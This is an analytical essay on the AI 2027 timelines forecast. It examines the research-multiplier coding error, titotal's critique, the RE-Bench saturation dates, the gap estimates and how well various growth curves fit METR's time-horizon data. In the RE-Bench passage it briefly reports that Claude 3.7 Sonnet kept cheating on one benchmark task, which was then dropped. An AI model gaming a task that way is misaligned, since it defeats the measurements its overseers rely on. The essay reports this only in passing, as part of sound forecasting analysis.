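Lifland and Jurkovic measured progress in "2024-months", each equal to the progress AI made in a month at the 2024 pace. The results of the growth curves described so far are in this unit. In Lifland's central run with a constant doubling time, for example, the horizon takes 73 of these months to reach ten work-years. Making the AI fast and cheap enough takes another 4, for a total of 77.

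The simulation then moves forward one day at a time and adds up progress until it reaches the total. Each day's progress depends on the research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it. The multiplier starts at about 1.1, because Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants were making algorithms improve 3 to 30% faster. By the time a superhuman coder exists, it rises to a median of 8.5 in Lifland's forecast (80% interval 2.5 to 40) and 5.5 in Jurkovic's (2 to 20). Both forecasters drew on AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement on what happens after the superhuman coder. There the multiplier reaches 250 for an AI that is vastly better at AI research than the best human.

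The multiplier applies to only half of AI progress. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the other half comes from growth in computing power, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. The overall pace of progress is therefore the average of the multiplier and 1. It starts at 1.05 times the 2024 pace and, with Lifland's median, ends at 4.75 times.

Between the two ends, the published code raises the multiplier by a constant percentage for each 2024-month of progress. Write m₀ for the starting multiplier, m₁ for the final one, and f for the share of the required progress that is complete. Then

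m = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^f

The table applies this to a run labelled exponential, in which each doubling takes four and a half 2024-months. The last two columns show the formula Lifland had meant to use.

| Share of progress completed | Multiplier in the published code | Calendar months per doubling | Intended multiplier | Calendar months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 4.3 | 1.10 | 4.3 |
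| 25% | 1.83 | 3.2 | 1.29 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 2.2 | 1.87 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 1.5 | 3.55 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 0.9 | 8.50 | 0.9 |

With either formula, the doubling time falls from more than four months to less than one month, so titotal objected to the label "exponential". AI Futures Project replied that it had meant exponential relative to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It said this was difficult to communicate and added a qualifier to the supplement.

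The multiplier depends on the share of the required progress completed, so AI's help shortens long and short runs by about the same proportion. With the published code and Lifland's medians, a run takes about 52% as many calendar months as 2024-months. The exponential run needs 77 2024-months and takes about 40 calendar months. The matching superexponential run needs 41 2024-months and takes about 21 calendar months, because superexponential growth and AI's help both shorten it.

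This design also has the odd consequence that an AI with a given horizon helps research more if the superhuman coder is close than if it is far away, even though the AI is the same in both cases.

### The error in the multiplier

Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, which is the speed-up itself. His intuition was that going from an X% speed-up to a 2X% speed-up is about equally hard for every X. The intended formula was

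m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^f

The code left out subtracting 1 before taking the mean and adding it back afterward. Halfway through a run, it took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. The intended formula takes the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, which is 0.87, and adds 1 to get 1.87. The published code therefore greatly overstated the effect of AI's help in the middle of each run, although the starting and final values were right.

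titotal exposed the problem with a backcast, which means running a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. The multiplier in the published code keeps shrinking as one goes back in time. It falls below 1, as if early AI tools had slowed research down. titotal's backcast gave a speed of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than it had been then. Jurkovic's own estimate of 3 to 30% allowed for nothing of the kind. To get a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 from the published formula, titotal calculated, one would have to lower the final multiplier to 1.17, which is hardly any speed-up at all.

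The AI Futures Project accepted that the code was wrong. The corrected multiplier can't fall below 1, however far back one calculates it. To test it, the group collected six people's estimates of how much past AI models had sped up research, before looking at the corrected formula's results. The estimates roughly matched those results. But the six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the actual speedups. The test shows that the corrected formula roughly matches what the forecasters believe, which the published one did not.

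Correcting the error delays Lifland's median for the time-horizon-extension method by about 9 months. With the intended formula, the central exponential run takes about 50 calendar months instead of 40, and the central superexponential run takes about 27 instead of 21. These figures leave out the slower growth in computing power and research staff that the authors expected later in the decade. The correction also changes how well each growth curve reproduces METR's past measurements.

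In his May 2025 update, before titotal published the critique, Lifland changed how the model accounts for AI's help with research. The new version calculates how much research labour AI adds, combines this with computing power, and assumes that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. Allowing for diminishing returns in this way delayed his median by 13 months for the time-horizon-extension method and 8 months for benchmarks-and-gaps, more than any other change in the update. But the faulty formula was still in the code, so the 9 months were in addition to this delay.

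The group's later *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the models behind AI 2027 did, in significant part because its estimate of how much AI will speed up research before that point is even lower.

### A date for saturating RE-Bench

The benchmarks-and-gaps method also uses a research multiplier, but applies it from a later date, when AI saturates METR's RE-Bench. The multiplier starts slightly higher, between 1.05 and 1.6, because an AI that good should already be of some use to researchers.

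Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven RE-Bench problems. They dropped one because an AI could do well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on it. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts and is roughly what they thought the best person would average.

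They estimated the date by fitting a logistic curve to the record scores. A logistic curve climbs slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. They set the ceiling themselves, at around 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. When titotal let a fitting program choose the ceiling, the curve was already almost flat in early 2025. Lifland replied that a ceiling of 0.5 made no sense, since METR's reference solutions score 1.0. He was right, and titotal didn't believe in that ceiling either. But the exercise shows that the scores weren't enough to determine the ceiling, so the date depended on the authors' estimate of it.

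The supplement said that changing the ceiling made little difference, about half a year for each 0.25. titotal objected that the ceilings tried were all well above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never saturate RE-Bench. AI Futures Project answered that the remark referred only to the range tried, and added words to make this clear. It defended the ceiling as an estimate informed by METR's figures for the highest achievable scores. Those figures average 1.67, however, which is below the lowest ceiling tried, according to titotal (1.75). By the supplement's estimate, a ceiling of 1.67 would delay saturation by more than half a year.

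The logistic curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, but the forecasters entered their own intervals into the simulation by hand. Lifland and FutureSearch used September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic used August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first claimed that the supplement left out these inputs, but withdrew the charge when the authors pointed to the table. He still thought readers would assume the simulation used the curve. AI Futures Project agreed that this hadn't been fully clear and added a sentence about it, but maintained that forecasters should adjust a trend when they have reason to distrust it.

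That is a fair defence of Lifland's interval, which is wide because he thought the curve left out too much uncertainty. It is a weaker defence of Jurkovic's forecast. The supplement says the curve is probably slightly too fast, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. Yet Jurkovic's most likely date was in mid to late 2025, before the curve's interval begins.

titotal's broader complaint was that this step had no purpose. The forecasters had a measured horizon for early 2025, but they skipped ahead to an uncertain date and then guessed the horizon, the doubling time and the research multiplier at that date. AI Futures Project said it basically agreed. An early version of the method had existed before METR published its paper on time horizons, and the authors ran short of time to rebuild it. They dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

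### The remaining gaps

The first gap after saturation is a longer time horizon. The AI must handle software projects that take people weeks, with clear instructions and automatic tests. Each later milestone keeps the earlier requirements and adds a harder one, so the AI must reach them in order. The table gives each forecaster's median in 2024-months, with the 80% interval in brackets. The FutureSearch column combines two forecasters.

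| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time horizon | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
| Complex codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Specialised skills of an AI company | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
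| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
| Unknown obstacles | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because medians of skewed distributions don't add up exactly. With Lifland's multiplier and the published code, his 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 rate take about 22 calendar months. Adding those to his central date for saturating RE-Bench, around the start of 2027, gives late 2028, close to the simulation's median of December 2028.

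FutureSearch's later date comes entirely from the gaps after the first one. Its forecasters gave the first gap, reaching a longer time horizon, less time than Lifland and Jurkovic did. But they gave the remaining gaps 62 months at the 2024 pace of progress, compared with 24.5 for Lifland and 16.6 for Jurkovic.

For complex codebases, the AI must change more than 20,000 lines of code in files totaling more than 500,000 lines. At the previous milestone, it changes at most 10,000 lines in files totaling up to 20,000. Lifland guessed that this was like a fourfold increase in size, or two doublings, which would take 6 months at 3 months each. He halved that because nothing else about the task gets harder. titotal noticed that in a superexponential run the doubling time would already be well below 3 months by then, and AI Futures Project conceded that the estimate might be inconsistent. FutureSearch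 doubted that one could extrapolate from small changes to such large ones, and thought companies might first have to create artificial training examples, which would be slow.

The biggest disagreement was about feedback. At this milestone, the AI gets only a vague description of the project and no tests to check its work against. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, developing an AI that can do it may take at least that long, because people need that time to produce examples or check the results. Lifland thought an AI able to finish long projects would already have most of the skills it needs for vague ones. But he admitted that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effects on real work had been smaller than he expected.

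The calculations behind these estimates are loose. Lifland estimated that a lack of automatic scoring would set AI back 1 to 18 months on RE-Bench. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is even harder to check, then kept 10 to 50% of the result because the AI would already have overcome the rest. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months, which has a central value of 6, although multiplying the central values of his three ranges gives about 4. Jurkovic arrived at a gap of 12 to 24 months and expected AI to have crossed half of it already. That leaves 6 to 12 months, but he entered a median of 3, partly because he thought training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other work.

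In a December 2025 note, the authors described a mistake in the estimate for cost and speed. Lifland had considered how long it would take to make the AI 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster, when he should have considered its speed and the number of copies a company can run. His corrected method gives 0.7 years using the RE-Bench trend and 1.9 years using Epoch AI's data on falling prices. His original figure was 6.9 months (about 0.6 years), so the RE-Bench trend barely changes the gap, but Epoch AI's data would more than triple it. Schwarz expected prices to fall about tenfold a year from then on, much more slowly than Lifland expected.

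titotal's main objection to the gaps was that they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can validate them. The supplement partly concedes this. It defines every milestone in terms of something an AI can or can't do, which makes the estimates testable in principle, but no benchmark yet exists that could test them. Lifland replied that an important obstacle doesn't go away because data on it are missing. In AI Futures Project's view, forecasters who left such factors out of a model would have to adjust for them by intuition anyway, and it is more transparent to write the numbers down. I.e. a reader can at least see that the feedback gap is 3 months for one forecaster and 18 for another.

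### How much the growth curve still matters

According to Lifland, inherent superexponential growth matters much less in this method than in time-horizon-extension, and the arithmetic supports this. His central estimate of the time horizon at RE-Bench saturation is about 2.7 hours, and the next milestone requires about 89 hours, or roughly two working weeks. The gap is five doublings, compared with sixteen between 15 minutes and ten work-years. At a starting doubling time of 3 months, five doublings take 15 2024-months if the doubling time is constant and 12 if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. The choice of curve therefore changes the result by 3 months in this method, compared with 36 in time-horizon-extension.

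However, the 3-month doubling time already includes some acceleration. The central estimate for March 2025 was 4.5 months, and the authors shortened it for the date of saturation partly because growth might be superexponential. They used the shorter value in every run, so even an "exponential" run assumes some acceleration before saturation and keeps its doubling time constant only afterwards, which titotal thought made little sense.

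AI Futures Project agreed that this was not ideal. It had wanted a single estimate that balanced the possible types of growth, and separate values would have complicated the model. It also said that the horizon step was not a large part of the method, so keeping the original doubling time would have changed little. Measured in 2024-months, five doublings at 4.5 each would take about 23 instead of 15. That would add 8 to Lifland's total of 42.5, but AI's help would roughly halve the delay in calendar time. The shortcut therefore moves the date by some months, though it matters more than the choice between the two curves. AI Futures Project also chose a shorter doubling time because it thought that an AI that reached the required horizon on METR's tasks would already exceed the milestone in some respects, such as coping with poor feedback.

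titotal also found that the method implied a strange path for the time horizon. In Lifland's central case, it rises from 15 minutes in spring 2025 to only 2.7 hours around the start of 2027, which means a doubling time of about 6 months. The doubling time then suddenly drops to 3. AI Futures Project answered that the two horizons are on different scales. This method measures task length by how long top experts take, and METR's testers might need about five times as long. On METR's scale, 2.7 hours would become nearly 14, and the doubling time before saturation would be about 3.7 months. Most of the sudden change disappears with that conversion, although the factor of five is itself a guess and the supplement didn't mention the difference in scale until December 2025.

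The method still depends heavily on the other kind of acceleration, AI speeding up research, which shortens every gap in the table. Without that speedup, Lifland's median would be four years later, titotal found.

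## How far the dates move when each input is changed

Switching off one input and rerunning the simulation shows how much the date depends on it. This is how titotal got the four-year delay, using the April version of the benchmarks-and-gaps method. Another LessWrong user first guessed that AI's help makes a superhuman coder arrive about 1.5 times faster, then ran the code without that help. The median moved back a little over two years, from about the start of 2029 to March 2031.

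It isn't clear why this delay is so much shorter than titotal's, but a hand calculation gives a figure closer to titotal's. With Lifland's central values, crossing the gaps takes about 20 months longer without AI's help, and much of that extra time falls after 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that by then human research would add to progress at half the earlier rate, and that growth in computing power would slow by half in 2029. These two slowdowns stretch the 20 months to more than three years.

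### Switching off both kinds of acceleration

In spring 2025, Johnson argued that the forecasters should run and publish tests like these. Lifland agreed that more of them would have been better in an ideal world, but said they would have taken much longer. He guessed that the overall conclusion about 2027 would have been similar, while Johnson thought it would have been different.

In May 2025 Lifland added an appendix to the supplement with four comparisons for each method. In three, he compared the full model with versions that left out inherent superexponential growth, AI's help with research, or both. In the fourth, he compared runs that never accelerate on their own with runs that all accelerate from the first day. He published the results as charts of the whole distributions.

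A month later he wrote that someone very confident that there is no inherent superexponential growth should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, but should still give it more than a 10% chance if they accept the rest of the model. The probability in the full models of May was roughly 25 to 40%. The remaining 10% must come from runs where the other inputs happen to favor an early date, such as those with a short doubling time and a low threshold.

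The table uses the central values of the April forecast to show how the two kinds of acceleration combine. It gives the calendar months from April 2025 to a superhuman coder under the time-horizon-extension method, calculated with Lifland's ten-year threshold and the published code. It leaves out the month or so that the authors subtracted for unreleased models.

| | With AI's help | Without AI's help |
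|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 21 months (January 2027) | 41 months (August 2028) |
| Constant doubling time | 40 months (August 2028) | 77 months (September 2031) |

Lifland's April median of August 2027 lies between the two results that include AI's help, as expected from a nearly even mix of the two curves. Removing either kind of acceleration delays the central superexponential run by about 19 months, but removing both delays it by 56 months. Each roughly halves the time, so together they cut it to about a quarter. A test that removes only one therefore greatly understates how much the early date depends on acceleration. The table also omits the slowdown that the simulation assumes in the late 2020s, which would delay the slowest case from September 2031 to about 2034.

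Once the error in the research multiplier is fixed, the curve and AI's help no longer have equal effects. The central superexponential run then takes 27 months. Removing the curve adds 24 months, and removing AI's help adds 14. For Jurkovic, whose threshold is much lower, AI's help had the larger effect in the published code. His central superexponential run takes 20 months. Removing the curve adds 9 months, and removing AI's help adds 13.

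### What the revisions of 2025 changed

Lifland's May update changed seven parts of the model. The table shows how many months each change added to his median.

| Change | Time-horizon-extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | +13 | +8 |
| Acceleration can begin at a longer horizon | +5 | −1 |
| A range for software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
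| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
| A range for the shrink rate | +1 | +1 |
| Sum of the rows | +21 | +13 |
| Actual change in the median | +18 | +15 |

The rows don't add up exactly because each comes from only 5,000 random runs, which leaves an error of a month or two. The new forecasts of staff and computing power moved only the benchmarks-and-gaps median, presumably because it falls later, when slower growth has had more time to affect the result.

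In April, both methods had the same probability of superexponential growth, although benchmarks-and-gaps starts at a longer horizon. Delaying the start of acceleration and tying it to the horizon made acceleration less likely at the start of time-horizon-extension but more likely in benchmarks-and-gaps.

The update moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon-extension model from August 2027 to February 2029. His 80% interval had run from October 2025 to 2039, and after the update it ran from April 2026 to 2052. The most likely year moved only from 2026 to 2027. Fixing the error in the research multiplier then moved the median to November 2029. AI Futures Project reported that the two changes together lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

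Of these 27 months, about 22 came from changes to how the model calculates the speed of research: 13 from diminishing returns and 9 from the corrected formula. Changes to the superexponential curve account for only about 6 (the figures add up to slightly more than 27 because of rounding and random error). Those 6 months don't measure the curve's full effect, because Lifland never removed it, and his update raised the share of runs that accelerate at some point. The fall from 55% to 30% shows the effect of assuming less help from AI while keeping the curve.

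AI Futures Project called the change in the median substantial but normal for this kind of work. It had expected mistakes, offered rewards for finding them, and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It compared the change to one in an earlier model of AI progress by the researcher Tom Davidson, where correcting some key inputs moved the median from around 2040 to around 2030. The comparison is fair, but it suggests that readers shouldn't put much weight on the median year of any such model. The group's stronger point is that a 30% chance by the end of 2027 is still large enough to plan for.

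### Varying one input at a time

Johnson went further and claimed that the two kinds of acceleration completely determined the headline result. He thought no other input made a meaningful difference, including the AIs' current abilities, the abilities a superhuman coder needs and the supply of computing power.

The next table checks this by moving each of Lifland's April inputs across its 80% interval while keeping the others at their central values. The results are in calendar months from April 2025, with AI's help modeled as in the published code. The April forecast gave no interval for the shrink rate, so that row uses 0.05 to 0.15 for comparison.

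| Input | Constant doubling time | Each doubling shorter |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs at their central values | 40 | 21 |
| Starting doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months | 23 to 79 | 13 to 41 |
| Final research multiplier, 40 down to 2.5 | 27 to 58 | 14 to 31 |
| Horizon threshold, 1 month to 1,200 years | 24 to 57 | 17 to 24 |
| Speed and cost, 0.5 to 30 months | 39 to 54 | 20 to 35 |
| Shrink rate, 0.15 down to 0.05 | no effect | 17 to 29 |

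Johnson was right about the threshold, which moves the date by only 7 months on the superexponential curve, but wrong about the starting doubling time, which has the largest effect in both columns. A superexponential run that starts at 9 months per doubling takes about as long as an exponential run at 4.5 months. Someone who doubts superexponential growth can therefore reach the same date as someone who accepts it by assuming a short enough starting doubling time.

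Making the AI fast and cheap also affects the dates more than the small central value for this step suggests. The step adds a fixed amount of progress to the end of each run, and a shrinking doubling time doesn't reduce that amount. If the step takes 30 months at the 2024 pace, the central superexponential run takes 14 months longer, which is twice the effect of moving the threshold across its whole interval.

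Raising the doubling time modestly, to AI Futures Project's later central value of 5.5 to 6 months, would have delayed the central exponential run by 8 to 13 months and the central superexponential run by 4 to 7 months. All the long runs in the table would take even longer in the full simulation, because it includes an assumed slowdown in the late 2020s.

### How much comes from the doubling time and how much from the curve

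METR's long-run trend, with a constant doubling time of 7 months, is the natural baseline for measuring the effect of the choices in the AI 2027 forecast. The next table starts from that trend and makes one change at a time. It leaves out AI's help and the months added for speed and cost.

| Growth from 15 minutes | To 240 hours (Jurkovic) | To 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months per doubling | 69 months | 114 months |
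| 4.5 months per doubling | 45 months | 73 months |
| 4.5 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

Shortening the starting doubling time from 7 months to 4.5 brings the forecast date forward by about 25 months at Jurkovic's threshold and 41 at Lifland's. Adding superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, brings it forward by about another 15 and 36 months. The shorter starting doubling time therefore appears to matter more at both thresholds, though only slightly at Lifland's. A forecaster who accepted the 4.5 months but rejected superexponential growth would still expect Lifland's threshold to be reached more than three years earlier than METR's long-run trend implies.

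But each share depends on the order of the changes. If the shrinking doubling time comes first, starting from 7 months, it saves 24 months at Jurkovic's threshold and 57 at Lifland's. The shorter starting doubling time then saves only 16 months at Jurkovic's threshold and about 20 at Lifland's. At Lifland's threshold, the shrinking doubling time therefore accounts for a little under half of the total saving in one order and almost three quarters in the other. Neither order is more correct, since each change saves fewer months when the other has already shortened the time to the threshold.

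Percentages avoid this problem, because percentage cuts multiply and the order makes no difference:

| Change | Cut in time, Jurkovic | Cut in time, Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 7 | 36% | 36% |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 35% | 50% |
| AI's help with research, published code | 40% | 48% |
| AI's help with research, corrected formula | 30% | 35% |

At Jurkovic's threshold, the starting doubling time and the superexponential curve matter equally. At Lifland's, the curve has the largest effect, because reaching a ten-year horizon takes many more of the late, short doublings. With the corrected formula, AI's help has the smallest effect of the three for Jurkovic and about the same effect as the starting doubling time for Lifland. The curve is therefore one of several reasons for the early dates, and the main one for a forecaster who believes a superhuman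 coder needs a horizon of years.

### What METR measured and what the authors judged

METR's data supplied the starting horizon of 15 minutes and the doubling times that Lifland and Jurkovic weighed against each other. On METR's tasks, AIs were already about 5 times faster than people and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average, so the AI 2027 timelines forecast cut its estimate for the speed and cost step from 6.9 months to 4.

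The authors set the other inputs by judgement. They decided how to weigh the doubling times, how likely superexponential growth was, and how quickly the doublings should shrink. They also chose the horizon threshold, the final research multiplier and the lead of internal models over public ones. METR's measurements informed some of these choices, but someone else could have chosen quite different values from the same measurements.

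The forecast also counted one piece of evidence more than once. Faster progress among the few models from 2024 onward in METR's data helped lower the forecast's starting doubling time to 4.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic then cited the same speed-up as the empirical reason for thinking growth might be superexponential. Johnson objected that AI's help with research, which the forecast adds separately, could explain the speed-up without any inherent acceleration.

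Using the speed-up for both inputs may be justified if growth is accelerating, because the current doubling time should then be shorter than the long-run average and keep getting shorter. But if growth is exponential, the long-run average is usually the better guide, unless the pace changed for good in 2024. The simulation used the same range of starting doubling times for both curves. If it had used 7 months for the exponential runs, Lifland's central exponential run would have ended in about mid-2030 instead of August 2028, even with the generous research multiplier in the published code.

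The AI 2027 team expected early dates before any of these calculations were made. Someone asked the team why it had drawn an accelerating curve through METR's data when a plain exponential would push its projected dates back by years. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the team had formed its views and mostly finished writing the scenario before METR published its graph, so the graph "wasn't causally relevant to our timelines". In another exchange he said that the graph had left him slightly relieved and had played only a small part in moving his median to 2028.

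So neither METR's measurements nor the method that extends them produced the early dates. The measurements could still support those dates, because people can form a view for other reasons and then find that new data fit it. A prediction made before the data arrive is also harder to tailor to them. Kokotajlo pointed out that he had predicted superexponential growth in a comment on METR's original graph, so results from later AI models could show whether he was right.

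The simulation is weaker support, because its authors already had a date in mind when they chose many of its inputs. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the inputs to his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that the number of free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. A forecaster could have got any date from spring 2026 to autumn 2031 by choosing between the two curves and moving only the starting doubling time within its 80% interval.

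## Which growth curves the data of early 2025 allowed

The forecasters could reach such different dates partly because METR's measurements fit many growth curves. In March 2025, METR had time horizons for 11 frontier models released over six years. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so two numbers describe it, a level and a slope. If the doubling time changes, the line bends, and describing the bend takes at least a third number. Eleven points give a good estimate of the slope but a much less certain estimate of the bend.

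### Why METR kept to a plain exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves to the data. The exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation, and the other two fitted poorly. The hyperbola's poor fit is only weak evidence against the AI 2027 curve. Both curves become infinite on a fixed date, but whenever the time left until that date halves, the horizon only doubles on a simple hyperbola, while it grows about 96-fold on the AI 2027 curve.

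They also considered a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially. This includes ordinary exponential growth as a special case, so it can never fit past data worse. But an ordinary exponential, with only two parameters, already fitted very well, and even the current version of the paper has only 12 frontier models. They therefore expected extra parameters to fit noise instead of improving the prediction. Similarly, the early part of a curve that levels off looks almost exactly like an exponential, so without any sign of a slowdown they thought it "essentially impossible" to predict whether or when one would come.

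Kwa and colleagues chose the simplest curve that fit the data, and did not claim to have ruled out acceleration. Their 80% interval for when AI would reach a one-month horizon was only about two years wide, but it assumed the trend would continue. They said most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from doubts about whether METR's tasks represent real work.

The oldest models matter a lot for detecting a bend in the trend, and METR's data on them are the least direct. At first METR had only models from 2023 and 2024, which gave a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars. To extend the trend back, it wrote 66 tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. GPT-2 couldn't run in the software for the longer tasks, so METR scored it zero on all of them. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested the closest substitutes. It also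 had few tasks that take people between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, which made horizons in that range hard to measure. Any bend in the trend depends on how consistent the old and new measurements are across this gap.

### What the faster growth since 2024 could mean

Kwa and colleagues gave three possible explanations for the faster growth since 2024. Companies had begun to reward models for getting the right result after a long sequence of actions. This "agency training" could have started a lasting, faster trend. It could also have been a one-time gain from easy improvements, after which growth would slow again. They thought agency training was more likely to raise the growth rate than to leave it unchanged. The third explanation was noise. Their estimates of the doubling time in 2024 ranged from about three months to nearly five, depending on which models and tasks they included. They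 left formally testing whether the slope had changed to future work, although in a later version of the paper they reported that o3 was well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006).

None of these readings implies a doubling time that keeps shrinking. As titotal pointed out, if agency training started a new trend, growth could still be exponential, but at a faster rate. The AI 2027 curve also requires assuming that similar speed-ups will follow.

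Some of the speed-up may also come from how people measured it. The shortest of the three doubling times that Lifland and Jurkovic weighed, about 2.5 months, came from SWE-bench Verified, where annotators estimated how long each bug fix would take an engineer who knew the code a little. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors four of the tasks labelled "under 15 minutes", the work took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the time for easy tasks makes the older, weaker models look worse than they were, which exaggerates the growth. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of less than a minute on SWE-bench Verified but more than six minutes on METR's tasks. For the stronger o1, the two figures were 51 and 39 minutes.

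METR's tasks may exaggerate the growth too. Most of the rise in time horizon from Claude 3 Opus to o1 fell between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings are easy to achieve. But METR may underestimate the length of its longest tasks, which would hide some recent progress.

Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, reportedly after seven months for GPT-4 but only one for xAI's Grok 3. They took this as evidence for superexponential growth, but titotal showed that it implies slower growth. Suppose the horizon doubles four times between two models released 24 months apart, giving a doubling time of 6 months. If the older model was ready 7 months before its release and the newer one only 1 month before, they were finished 30 months apart and the real doubling time is 7.5 months. Companies may improve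 a model before releasing it, so the size of the effect is unclear. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

### Two accelerating curves with the same past

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 80% horizons, each with three free numbers. The first is the forecast's own superexponential curve without AI's help. Its best fit has a horizon of 9.5 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of 0.3855 years (4.6 months) and a shrink rate of 8.38%. The second is a curve that titotal called "quadexp". Its published parameters and dates match the formula

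H(t) = H0 × 2^(A t² + B t)

where t is the number of years since April 2025, H0 is 9.5 minutes, A is 0.1 and B is 2.17. If A were zero, this would be exponential growth with 2.17 doublings a year. With A at 0.1, the pace rises by 0.2 doublings a year every year. The doubling time therefore falls from 5.5 months in 2025 to 3.8 months in 2030 and keeps falling, but the horizon never becomes infinite.

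The table gives the 80% horizon on each curve.

| Date | Each doubling 8.38% shorter | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| April 2021 | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| April 2023 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| April 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| April 2027 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| April 2028 | 4 work-months | 27 hours |
| April 2029 | 800 work-years | 1.2 work-months |
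| January 2030 | infinite | 6 work-months |

Between 2019 and 2025 the two curves never differ by more than about 15%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for any single model. titotal called the difference in fit negligible. By 2029, however, the time horizon on one curve is thousands of times longer than on the other.

The curves differ less sharply in the dates that matter for the forecast. The first curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold in January 2028 and Lifland's in October 2028. Quadexp fits the data equally well but reaches them in mid-2029 and mid-2031, about 16 months later for Jurkovic and 30 months later for Lifland, not counting any help from AI.

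The first fit also partly supports the authors, because it comes close to the 4.5 months and 10% they had chosen. If growth follows this type of curve, their numbers were reasonable. But the fit already includes any acceleration that AI's help had caused by 2025, and the forecast adds much more of that help on top. According to titotal, both fits match the past better than the curves the forecast used.

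In a reply to titotal, Lifland agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally have covered several. He found quadexp less plausible than his own curve, assuming growth accelerates at all. That opinion is defensible, but the April simulation used the same type of curve for all its superexponential runs, so its spread of dates did not reflect the difference of 16 to 30 months between the two curves.

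### Six curves

To show the range of growth curves the data allowed, titotal drew six, each with a rationale for which measurements to trust. The table gives the approximate dates when each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Curve | Story behind it | 240 hours (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | The 2024–2025 pace is right, each doubling is 20% shorter, and the earliest models don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
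| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's central values, with AI's help | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | Growth is exponential at the 2024–2025 pace, and earlier models don't count | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth has been speeding up gently all along | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR | The long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

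titotal endorsed none of these curves and did not consider them equally likely. The 10-hour ceiling in the last one is arbitrary, because the data contain no information about where a ceiling might be. Real progress could also stall and restart in ways that no smooth curve captures.

Two of the curves, "new normal" and METR's, are plain exponentials, but they reach Lifland's threshold six years apart. Someone who rejects superexponential growth therefore still has to decide whether the faster pace of 2024 will last, and that decision can matter as much as the shape of the curve. AI Futures Project agreed that people can draw many lines through the data and reach different conclusions, and said that this part of the critique would have suited its own blog.

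The simulation covered some of this range, but it had no runs in which the horizon levels off. Even the subexponential runs eventually reach the threshold.

### Running the forecast backwards

titotal backcast the time horizon as well as the research multiplier, arguing that a model of AI progress should work in both directions because 2025 is not a special year. With Jurkovic's central values and the published code, the superexponential curve did not match METR's past measurements at all. The exponential curve came closer, though titotal still did not think the match was particularly strong.

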